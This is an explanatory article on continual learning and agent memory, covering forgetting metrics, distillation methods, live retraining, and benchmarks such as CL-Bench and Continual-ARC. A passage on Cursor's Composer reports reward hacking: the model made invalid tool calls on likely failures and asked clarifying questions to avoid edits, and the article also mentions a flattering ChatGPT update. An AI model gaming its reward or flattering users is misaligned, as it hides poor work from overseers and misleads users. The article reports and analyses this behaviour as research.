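Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new material. It happens because a network uses many of the same weights for different abilities. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% when they trained only LoRA adapters.

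That experiment measures forgetting on a benchmark unrelated to the training. An evaluator can also measure it on earlier tasks from the same stream. If M(j, k) is the score on task k after training stage j, and there are K tasks, then

forgetting = the average over tasks k < K of [the highest M(j, k) for any j ≥ k, minus M(K, k)].

If a model scores 60% on an early task and 52% on the same task at the end, its forgetting is 8 percentage points. This measure can miss losses on tasks outside the stream. If the stream contains only hotel bookings, the model could lose its ability to write code without changing the figure.

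### Online Experiential Learning

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, combine written lessons with distillation. Their system, OEL, was built at Microsoft Research for models that are already in use, and each round has four steps:

1. The deployed model acts, and the program saves the transcripts, including the environment's text feedback.
2. The model reads between 15 and 50 transcripts in turn and adds lessons to a growing list. It does this ten times, producing ten different lists.
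3. The program uses these lists as the teacher's notes and distils them into the weights.
4. The updated model goes back into use and produces new transcripts.

The third step uses a method from the same group's earlier paper, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026). During training, the student writes only the next response from a recorded position, and that response is never executed. The company training the model therefore doesn't need access to the user's systems. It also doesn't need a reward, because the lessons come from text feedback.

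Dong and colleagues tested OEL on two small games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3-by-3 grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a 6-by-6 grid. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Game and model | Experience used | No experience | Experience in context | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Raw transcripts | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
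| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Extracted lessons | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Lessons from Qwen3-4B | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Its own lessons | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Lessons distilled into the weights worked better than the same kind of lessons placed in the context. Part of the advantage may come from extra practice, because each round of distillation also used positions from at least 1,280 further games. Raw transcripts were almost useless as training material, so extracting good lessons is as important for weight updates as for a text memory. The small model also learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, possibly because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it.

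Win rates rose again in later rounds, and by the third round Qwen3-1.7B's responses in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter. The researchers checked for forgetting with an instruction-following test. The score stayed close to its starting level with OEL but declined when they trained the student on the teacher's responses. Training a model on its own responses, called on-policy training, tends to cause less forgetting because the model has to change less.

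OEL releases its updates in batches. In these experiments, it put the final weights from each round into use without first testing them against earlier versions. The games' rules never changed, so the results don't show whether a later round could remove a lesson that had become false.

### CLaaS

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built *CLaaS*, a service that trains an adapter while the agent works. The agent sends its requests to an ordinary chat interface, and the service stores each interaction with its reward. A second processor repeatedly draws random batches from these, trains on them and loads the new adapter into the running model. The service doesn't test the adapter before loading it, so CLaaS comes much closer to continuous updating than OEL does.

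To learn more from each interaction, the service trains on it several times. But the model keeps changing, so the stored responses gradually stop resembling what it would write now. To correct for this, the program computes the ratio ρ, the probability of the stored response under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. It then maximises

Σ_t min(ρ_t × A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t),

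where "clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a successful response stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was originally. The correction has limits. With one algorithm, REINFORCE++, results improved as the maximum age of an interaction rose to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

In the experiment, Fallah and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-8B obeyed a set of complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. They used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the attacker adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. PPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning algorithms that use the reward. SDPO is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees text feedback on the attempt.

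| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | | | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

Success on unseen groups is the best evidence of learning, because the final score includes scenarios the model trained on. SDPO has a large lead on both measures.

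The comparison with in-context learning doesn't show whether lessons are better stored in the weights than in a text memory, because the in-context agent received examples from earlier scenarios, not lessons extracted from them. Dong and colleagues found raw transcripts much less useful than lessons. The forgetting figures cover only other scenarios of the same kind, so they don't show whether the model kept its general abilities. A checking program scored every response, and few real services could do that.

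### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, studied distillation using a demonstration of the right answer instead of a note. On a set of tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct call 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with a demonstration in its context, so the model could act as its own teacher.

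The researchers tested whether the method can add facts by using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen in its original training. They asked the model both direct questions and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
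| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Retrieval of the correct article | 91% | 100% |

Retrieval still did slightly better, without changing any weights. But the experiment assumed that the search always returned the right article, which a real memory can't guarantee.

Self-distillation also caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues measured general abilities as the average score on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming. When they trained one model on three skills in sequence, it kept each skill while learning the next with self-distillation, whereas with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined once training moved on.

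Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it was four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. The student model sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." and used them when there was no text.

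A follow-up, *iSDFT* (2026), points out that the self-distillation loss is smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly. The training therefore favours learning over keeping old behaviour. This is a good choice when the demonstration is reliable, but feedback from live use is often unreliable.

### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues' method limits forgetting by restricting which weights can change. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, which are trainable weights inside the network, not text. For each token, the model reads only 32 slots in each of four parallel searches.

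Some slots are useful for almost any text, for example because they help with grammar, and changing them would cause widespread damage. To find the slots specific to a new fact, the program gives each slot i the score

[c(i) / total reads] × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)],

where c(i) is how often the model reads the slot while processing the new fact, N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and n(i) is the number of those batches in which the model reads the slot. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot that the model reads in all of them scores log(1001/1001) = 0, however often the new fact uses it. The program updates only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the trivia experiment, and freezes everything else.

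With the sparse method, the model's score on NaturalQuestions fell by 11%, compared with 89% for full training and 71% for LoRA, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. The sparse method used a different training algorithm from the other two because that gave the best results, but it still caused less forgetting when all three used the same algorithm.

The original version needs a model that had memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to existing models and reports that they learned quickly with little forgetting, while full training severely damaged mathematical reasoning. Both versions require full access to the model's weights, so neither can be used with a model available only through a company's interface.

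### Training on text the model writes itself

A passage of text can be poor training material even when it contains the right facts. VentureBeat reports that in SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), MIT researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write its own training material. These "self-edits" are training examples and instructions for using them. SEAL trains a copy of the model on each self-edit, tests the copy, and rewards self-edits that improve its score.

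*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares SEAL with simpler training by testing models on questions about Wikipedia passages that are not in the context. When a model had to learn one passage at a time, its accuracy was 31.9% before training, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 46.7% with SEAL. With 200 passages in one training run, fine-tuning reached 32.0% and SEAL 43.2%. SEAL needs test questions while it learns to write self-edits, and training a separate copy of the model for each self-edit takes a lot of compute. Repeated self-edits can also cause forgetting.

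Test-time training makes a more temporary change. Before answering a question, the program briefly trains the model on material from that question, such as the solved examples in a puzzle. It usually restores the original weights afterwards, so this isn't an online update. Behrouz and colleagues report that, on eight visual puzzles, a small model had a success rate of 0% with examples in its context, 10% with test-time training and 72.5% with SEAL.

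Their own method has a waking phase, in which the model takes in new data, and a sleep phase with two stages. In the first stage, the model uses distillation to move recent knowledge from fast-changing parts of the network into newly activated weights in slower-changing parts. Adding new weights disturbs the old ones less, which should limit forgetting. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own training examples, much as in SEAL, and learns from those that seem most useful.

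The method scored 48.9% with single passages and 46.2% with 200. Without dreaming, the step in which the model writes its own examples, the scores were 35.7% and 36.2%, so most of the gain came from those examples. In the test most relevant to forgetting, models had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from their earlier training. A model that relied on in-context learning lost most of what it had gained, while one with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

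Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented this work to a wider audience on 27 October 2026. The model makes its long-term updates in periodic sleep phases rather than after each interaction, and the experiments use benchmarks rather than feedback from product users. A different paper with the same title, *Language Models Need Sleep* by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, describes a model that compresses recent context into fast-changing weights before clearing that context. Its main aim is to handle long contexts efficiently, not to learn from feedback.

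### What makes live use harder

In a simulator, a training program can run the same task many times. The GRPO algorithm relies on this, using the average reward from a group of attempts at one task as the baseline. If three attempts fail with a reward of 0 and one succeeds with a reward of 1, the baseline is 0.25 and the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 before any scaling. A live agent gets only one attempt at each customer's booking, so there is no group to average, and CLaaS has to use algorithms that estimate the advantage in other ways.

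Rewards may also arrive late or not at all. A hotel guest might discover a wrong date only at check-in, weeks after the agent made the booking. OEL learns from text instead of a reward, but the transcript must still contain some sign that the date was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses the user's next message. The teacher sees that message but the student doesn't, and distillation trains the model to respond as it would have with hindsight. Training on real conversations improved results on standard benchmarks without reducing other abilities. However, the method can't learn from a response if the user doesn't reply to it.

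Users also want different things, and training shared weights on one user's preference changes the model for everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses this by splitting each message into parts that should change the model's default behaviour, parts that should apply only under certain conditions, and parts that should have no positive effect on training. For example, a user might write, "The hotel search needs the day first, and please keep your answers short." The first half is useful for every user of that search, but the second should apply only to people who ask for short answers.

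### Companies that retrain on live use

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes providers retraining deployed models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, rather than after each interaction.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has gone much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company retrained its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of its users. Daily Dose of DS dates the announcement to March 2026. Each cycle took about five hours:

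1. Collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current version.
2. Convert users' reactions into rewards.
3. Update all the model's weights.
4. Run the new version through a set of tests.
5. Release it if the tests show no significant decline.

Cursor released its updates in batches after testing them, and could do so several times a day. This short cycle kept the training close to on-policy, meaning that the model being trained was nearly the same as the one that had produced the data. The feedback signal was noisy, so each update needed a lot of data. A company with a few hundred bookings a day therefore could not copy this approach directly.

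In Cursor's comparison between versions with real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor did not publish the starting rates or the number of users. These metrics also measure quality only indirectly, since an edit may stay in the code because nobody has noticed a bug in it.

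Composer also found ways to earn better rewards without doing better work, a problem called reward hacking. At first, the program discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

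User approval can also be a misleading reward. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model excessively flattering. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to detect with real users than with a simulator, because real users complain when the work is bad. That is plausible for broken code, which soon causes problems, but less so for flattery, which many users like.

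Cursor trains its models only partly on live data. It credits the improvements in the later Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

Another reason to release updates in batches is that each new version has to be checked again. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is the loss of its certification, not the computing time. Safety reviews, benchmark results and integration tests apply to a specific set of weights, and nobody can repeat them for each version if the weights change every few minutes. The paper proposes a way to update a compressed model without changing the released file, but it is unclear whether this would satisfy the people who rely on the checks.

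### Combining text and weights

*Learning, Fast and Slow* trains a model's weights while also improving the text in its context. The text holds task-specific details, so the weights have to change less. On reasoning tasks, this method needed as little as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning alone did. The resulting models also stayed closer to the original, with up to 70% less Kullback–Leibler divergence, and they forgot less and learned the next task more easily.

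The same division would suit the booking agent. The hotel search's date format can stay in a note, because the service may change it and the agent can correct a note immediately. The habit of testing an unfamiliar search with a date after the 12th of the month is a better candidate for the weights, because it would still be useful if the format changed.

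## Testing whether an agent has learned from experience

An agent can make every booking correctly without having learned from earlier ones, because the model may already have been able to do the task. Lorica (2026) points out in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. A rising score doesn't prove learning either, since the later tasks may be easier.

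Many memory benchmarks test recall instead. The evaluator gives the system a long history and asks about it, for example which date format the hotel search accepted. A correct answer shows that the system can find the information, but not that the agent will use it the next time it writes a request. Chao and colleagues' systems often retrieved a new fact and then acted on the old one. A recall test can also miss a lesson stored in the weights if it changes what the agent does but the agent can't report it.

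### Comparing an agent with its own fresh start

A better test is to compare a stateful run, in which the agent keeps its experience from one task to the next, with a stateless run of the same tasks, in which it doesn't. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on task t as

g(t) = r_stateful(t) − r_stateless(t),

where r is the reward, meaning the score on that task. Anything that makes the task easy or hard for this agent affects both terms, so the difference isolates the effect of experience.

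Raw gains are hard to compare across tasks because an agent that already scores well has little room to improve. The normalised gain divides by that room:

normalised gain = (stateful average − stateless average) / (maximum − stateless average).

If an agent averages 0.40 out of 1 without its experience and 0.55 with it, the normalised gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalised gain of 25%, although its raw gain is a third as large. The second agent is better to deploy, so an evaluator should report the score as well as the gain.

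The gain is negative when experience makes the agent perform worse. In Zhou and colleagues' reversal experiment, for example, the outdated append-only memory had a normalised gain of −14%.

Chance can also produce an apparent gain. Suppose an agent's average score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. With five stateful and five stateless runs, the standard error of the gain is 0.10 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.06, so a gain of 0.15 is probably real. With five stateful runs and one stateless run, the standard error is 0.10 × √(1/5 + 1) = 0.11, and the same gain could easily be due to chance.

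Both runs also need the same tools. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents sometimes lost the ability to solve earlier tasks because they had more tools, written skills or specialist agents to choose from. In the largest case, adding specialist agents reduced performance on earlier tasks by 34.7%, with no change to the model. An evaluator comparing this month's agent with last month's could mistakenly blame the memory for such a loss.

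### CL-Bench

Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench, or CL-Bench, in June 2026. It has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems with a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working through them.

| Task | Problems | What the agent can discover | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | What the disguised tables and columns contain | Correct answers after few queries |
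| Software repair | 19 | Where code is and how to test it in two projects | Working fixes in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | All the channels in use, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied frequencies accurately |
| Patient survival | 20 | Factors that predict survival across five biased studies | Estimates close to the true survival rates |
| Poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Profit per hand |
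| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices | Accurate forecasts |

To be accepted, a task had to leave agents plenty of room to improve, and its early problems had to provide information that helped with later ones. Two or three experts in each field also checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help agents do it better.

The sequences include concept drift, a change in the environment that makes earlier lessons false, but in some tasks the drift is only apparent. A radio channel that goes silent still belongs on the agent's list, so a memory that discards whatever it hasn't seen recently would do badly at radio monitoring. A memory that never discards anything would do badly with the database, where the agent should stop relying on a column once it has been replaced.

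Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory. The simplest setup keeps the whole conversation in the context as the agent moves from problem to problem. They call this in-context learning, but here the experience carries over to later tasks, so it works like a memory that saves everything and loads it in full. In the notepad setup, the model keeps structured notes that the program adds to its next prompt. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook. Claude Code and Codex each work in one conversation per task and summarise it when it grows too long.

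The table groups eight of the systems by model and includes gains from the paper and from the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, as of 25 November 2026.

| Model | Memory | Normalised gain, paper | Normalised gain, leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole conversation | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 24.1% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 24.1% | $38.60 |
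| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 22.4% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole conversation | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.7% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 15.6% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. The evidence is strongest in the comparison with ACE, which gained less than half as much at more than three times the cost. It is weak for Mem0, which did as well as keeping the whole conversation on the same model in the paper and slightly better on the leaderboard. The notepad did worse than keeping the whole conversation with both models, but with GPT-5.4 it trailed by 12 percentage points in the paper and only 3 on the leaderboard.

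The figures are averages of five runs, except for Codex, which had one. Each stateless baseline had only one run, so the ± ranges don't include chance variation in the baseline.

The best system, Sonnet 4.6 with the whole conversation in context, made most of its gains in a few tasks. It clearly improved at sales forecasting and radio monitoring but learned almost nothing useful in the software, poker and survival tasks. In the survival task, the agent receives no score between problems and has to notice for itself that a pattern in one study doesn't hold in the others. None of the twelve systems did this, although the experts had judged the structure learnable.

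A gain of 25.4% doesn't mean that the agent learned only a quarter of what it could have. To get the maximum score on the database task, for example, the agent would have to answer every question correctly without making any queries, including the first question, when it knows nothing about the database.

### How agents clung to wrong beliefs about a database

In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews. The researchers shortened the column names and made the conventions inconsistent, so that electronics prices are in whole cents while other prices are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 − (queries used)/15, and a wrong answer scores 0.

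One question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that already knows the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent that has to rediscover them might need three and score 0.80. Experience therefore adds only 0.13 if both agents answer correctly, but it can add 0.93 if it prevents a wrong answer, which scores zero. This fits the results, in which Sonnet 4.6's stateless score often fell to zero while its stateful score stayed above a certain level.

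After question 20, the database changes. A new column holds updated electronics prices, but the old column remains. Another new column, for verified purchases, is filled in for only 70% of its rows. The program splits one set of timestamps into years and months and deletes 30% of the original values. It also adds "_legacy" to one table's name and removes some of its rows. A query that uses the table's old name fails with an error, but a query on the old price column still runs and returns an outdated price.

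Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form a wrong belief early in a task and keep it even after learning that their answers were wrong. Feedback that an answer is wrong doesn't identify the cause, which could be the choice of price column, the filter or the arithmetic. An agent that is sure it chose the right column will tend to look for the mistake elsewhere. It could instead test that belief by looking up one product in both price columns.

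### Stability and plasticity

An agent can fail to learn because it loses old knowledge or because it is slow to pick up new knowledge. CL-Bench separates the two by measuring gains after the environment changes. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when only earlier knowledge can help. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when the agent can also learn from feedback in the new conditions.

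In the poker task, the agent plays 20 hands against an opponent who calls every bet, then 30 against an aggressive one, then meets the first opponent again. Using the right strategy against the first opponent on hand 51 counts towards stability, and recovering it over the next few hands counts towards plasticity.

Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad showed the most stability but adapted less well to new information. The whole-conversation setup and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with the whole conversation showed almost no stability, which suggests that they learned each set of conditions while it lasted and carried little over to the next.

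The stability scores depend on few observations. If every change of stage counts, there are only 14 changes among the 301 problems, and the database task has only one. An agent can also score low without having forgotten what it learned. On hand 51, it may remember the first opponent but not yet know who it is playing.

None of the systems in CL-Bench changed the model's weights, so the results show nothing about adapters or retraining.

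### What newer models write down

All the models in CL-Bench date from before June 2026, and by 25 November nobody had added a newer one to the leaderboard. The best evidence on newer models comes from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026. It starts from the problem that an agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what comes next.

According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account from a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic reused the database task. Claude answered each question in a new session and could keep only a folder of notes. After each answer, it learned the correct one and could write a note for later questions. The models used the folder very differently:

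| Model | What it wrote |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of untested guesses about why an answer was wrong |
| Opus 4.7 | One reference document that began to separate checked facts from unconfirmed ones |
| Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections to wrong ones |
| Opus 5 | Rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering later questions |

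Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, proposing a cause, testing it and saving the result as a rule. EvoBelief does something similar with special code, but Opus 5 decides for itself what counts as a test.

Better notes did not keep increasing the gain. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same as Opus 5 with memory but slightly higher without it, so their gain was slightly smaller. With made-up numbers, if the score with memory is 0.70 and the score without it rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the normalised gain falls from 50% to 45%. The newer models had learned no less about the database but needed the notes a little less.

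Anthropic also had models play *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which badges mark progress, with a folder for notes. 机器之心 gives these counts after about 10,000 steps:

| Model | Files | Folders | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | 225 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9, plus a main file | 2 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character. The game kept changing, so these records went out of date, and the model spent more and more time managing them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 saved plans, routes and rules it had tested, and left out facts that the screen always shows, such as its money and position. After seven balls in a row failed to catch an easy Pokémon, it changed the timing of its button presses and noted that this had worked. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of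 notes and finished the game.

These runs show that the models choose different things to save, but they don't measure how much the notes helped. Fable 5 is a much stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and might have won more badges without notes. Only a run with an empty folder would separate the effect of the notes from the effect of using a stronger model.

### Whether to tell a model what to save

Anthropic found that current models do better when they choose what to save. In the database task, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 clearly improved when told only that a memory folder was available. When the researchers added a rule to record only failures, both models lost most of that gain, 机器之心 reports. This is probably because successful queries contain much of what a later question needs, such as the right table and the unit of its prices.

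The older Sonnet 4.6 needed instructions. It read its notes before fewer than half of its answers, while Sonnet 5 did so before nine in ten. When the researchers told it to read the notes first and then test its explanations for wrong answers, its score almost doubled.

Explaining what the memory is for can help stronger models too. In one test, agents read company contracts and built linked pages of notes, which Claude used to write a legal briefing. The basic instructions did not say that contract terms mattered most. Several agents wrote to the same table and overwrote each other's entries, and the briefing covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude reviewed the failures and revised the instructions so that each contract had its own page with the terms quoted exactly. The next briefing covered more facts.

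### Correcting a note against the transcript

Anthropic also tested dreaming, its offline review of notes and past sessions, on a mistake in the Pokémon game. Claude had to cross Mount Moon from west to east. It wrote that a building it used as a landmark was on the east side, when it was actually on the west, and concluded that it had already crossed. It then fell down a one-way slope near the entrance and landed on the road it had come from. It took this as a sign that it had gone too far west, which was consistent with its incorrect note.

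With that note in its folder, Claude fell down the slope three times and never reached the next city. A review of the same notes against the session records found and corrected the error. Claude then walked back to the mountain and reached the city. Both runs began from the same folder, so this is better evidence about memory than the badge counts, but it is a single case that Anthropic chose to illustrate the method.

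The review also improved answers to questions about a large collection of documents. Anthropic gave Opus 5 about 350,000 internal files and had it build a linked set of pages over up to 128 sessions. On 25 questions, it met 53% of the grading criteria with a search tool alone, 48% at best with the pages alone, and 61% with both. In another test, with ten short documents, the pages grew to 1.77 times the size of the originals, so they did not condense the material. In these tests the model learned from reading, not from feedback on its own actions, so the scores are weak evidence of whether it can correct a belief that turns out to be wrong.

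### Continual-ARC

CL-Bench and Anthropic's experiments leave out training. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares notes and weight updates on the same tasks. The tasks are ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The agent sees each of 25 rules eight times, with gaps in between and a new grid every time, so it can reuse a rule but not an old answer.

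The agent receives one penalty point for each wrong answer and one for each worked example it requests, with a limit of eight of each. If it fails to solve the puzzle, it receives the full 16 points. An agent that remembers a rule perfectly receives no penalty points when that rule returns.

This leads to a stricter definition of the maximum than CL-Bench has. Even an agent with perfect memory has to pay the first time it meets a rule, so Lenton and colleagues divide the saving by what such an agent could save:

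share learned = (cost without memory − actual cost) / (cost without memory − cost with perfect memory).

Suppose an agent without memory spends 40% of its budget each time it encounters a puzzle. With perfect memory, it would spend 40% on the first of eight encounters and nothing on the rest, an average of 5%. If it spends an average of 26%, it has saved 14 percentage points out of a possible 35, so it has learned 40% of what it could have.

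At the end, the researchers stop all learning and test the agent on 100 new grids for rules it has met, to see what it remembers, and on 100 puzzles with rules it has not met, to see whether it has become better at solving puzzles in general. The table gives the share of the cost that each method saved compared with the same method without its experience.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, familiar rules | Qwen3.5-9B, new rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, familiar rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, new rules |
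|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the worked examples | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| Saving a tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Agent software as shipped | −1% | −1% | 25% | 0% |
| Agent software with expert instructions | 3% | About 0% | 74% | 7% |
| Training the weights | 57% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |

The agent software, prime-agent, can run code and save notes. As shipped, it did worse than a simple program that stored the examples the model had obtained and showed them to the model again. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but prime-agent loaded only six notes each time and chose them before receiving the puzzle. The model got the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions.

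Lenton and colleagues saw similar problems with GPT-6 Luna, a newer model than any in CL-Bench, in three agent programs. In prime-agent, the model never marked a note for use in later sessions. Hermes-agent loaded its notes every time, but they contained only general advice. Openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory. As shipped, none of the three produced measurable savings. When the instructions told the model to write a program for each rule, test it, store it and reuse it, all three saved between 62% and 72% on familiar rules.

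That seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that strong models need only a general pointer. The difference may come from the memory systems, since Anthropic's models could read the whole folder, whereas these programs often did not show the model the useful note or never stored it. The models and tasks also differed. Lenton and colleagues also report that some of prime-agent's built-in skills, including one for refining its memory, did not load in their runs, so the version they tested may have been weaker than intended.

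Training was the only method that measurably helped on new rules. After each round, a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, generated its own replies to the situations Qwen3.5-9B had reached, and the program trained an adapter on those replies. With two users, who supplied 50 puzzle rules in total, the saving on new rules rose from 29% to 40%. With four users and 100 rules, it was 39%.

Part of this benefit came from learning to operate prime-agent. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in prime-agent and 31 in a simple loop without tools. This low baseline in prime-agent makes the saving look larger. After training, the model solved between 47 and 52, well above both scores, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves.

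The lessons came from a stronger model that also had the expert instructions, so the result doesn't show that an agent can learn this much from its own feedback. The researchers tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, which need no such teacher, but neither worked. Fallah and colleagues had more success with self-distillation in CLaaS, but their teacher received text feedback on each attempt. In Continual-ARC, the agent learns only whether its answer was right.

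### Whether the June result holds for current models

CL-Bench's main finding is that keeping the whole conversation works better than a dedicated memory system, but this may depend on the models tested. Sonnet 4.6, which filled Anthropic's memory folder with untested guesses, gained less with the notepad than with the whole conversation. Poor notes could explain this result, but a failure to read them can't, because CL-Bench loaded the notepad automatically. Opus 5 and later models write better notes, so the notepad would probably work better with them.

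But better models may also make better use of a full conversation. Anthropic's database experiment compared having a folder of notes to having no memory, so it can't show whether models have improved more at using notes or at using a full conversation. It also covers only one of the six tasks.

In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that the simple approach of letting an agent search its own raw logs still works better than specialised memory systems, and that dreaming adds no further benefit with strong models. Hatchery is a vendor, so its result needs independent confirmation, but it fits the Mount Moon case, where the review corrected the note by consulting the session records. An agent able to search those records might have found the mistake itself.

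The finding is most likely to hold for short histories. CL-Bench's longest sequence has 120 problems, and most of the experience fits in the context window. A booking agent with thousands of past sessions can't fit them all in its context window, so it has to search its logs or rely on notes. CL-Bench did not compare those two options at that scale.

A builder should assume that an elaborate memory system is no better than the raw records until a test on the actual task shows otherwise. For the booking agent, the test should compare three versions: one that starts fresh each time, one that can search its old transcripts, and one with the memory system. Each should make the same bookings several times, with new dates and at least one change of format partway through. If transcript search and the memory system do equally well, the memory system is worth keeping only if it makes the agent cheaper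 or faster to run.

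## Why repeated rewriting can make a memory worse

A memory that helps after 20 tasks may do harm after 400, so a test's result can depend on when the builder runs it. This can happen because, in many designs, the model keeps rewriting its notes as new episodes arrive, and each rewrite can lose something. If each rewrite had a 98% chance of preserving a given detail (a made-up figure), the detail would have an 82% chance of surviving ten rewrites but only a 13% chance of surviving a hundred. If the program has discarded the original episodes, the agent can't recover a lost detail.

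### Memories built from correct solutions

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting damages a memory even when the episodes contain no mistakes. The systems it studied included ACE, which a different group developed.

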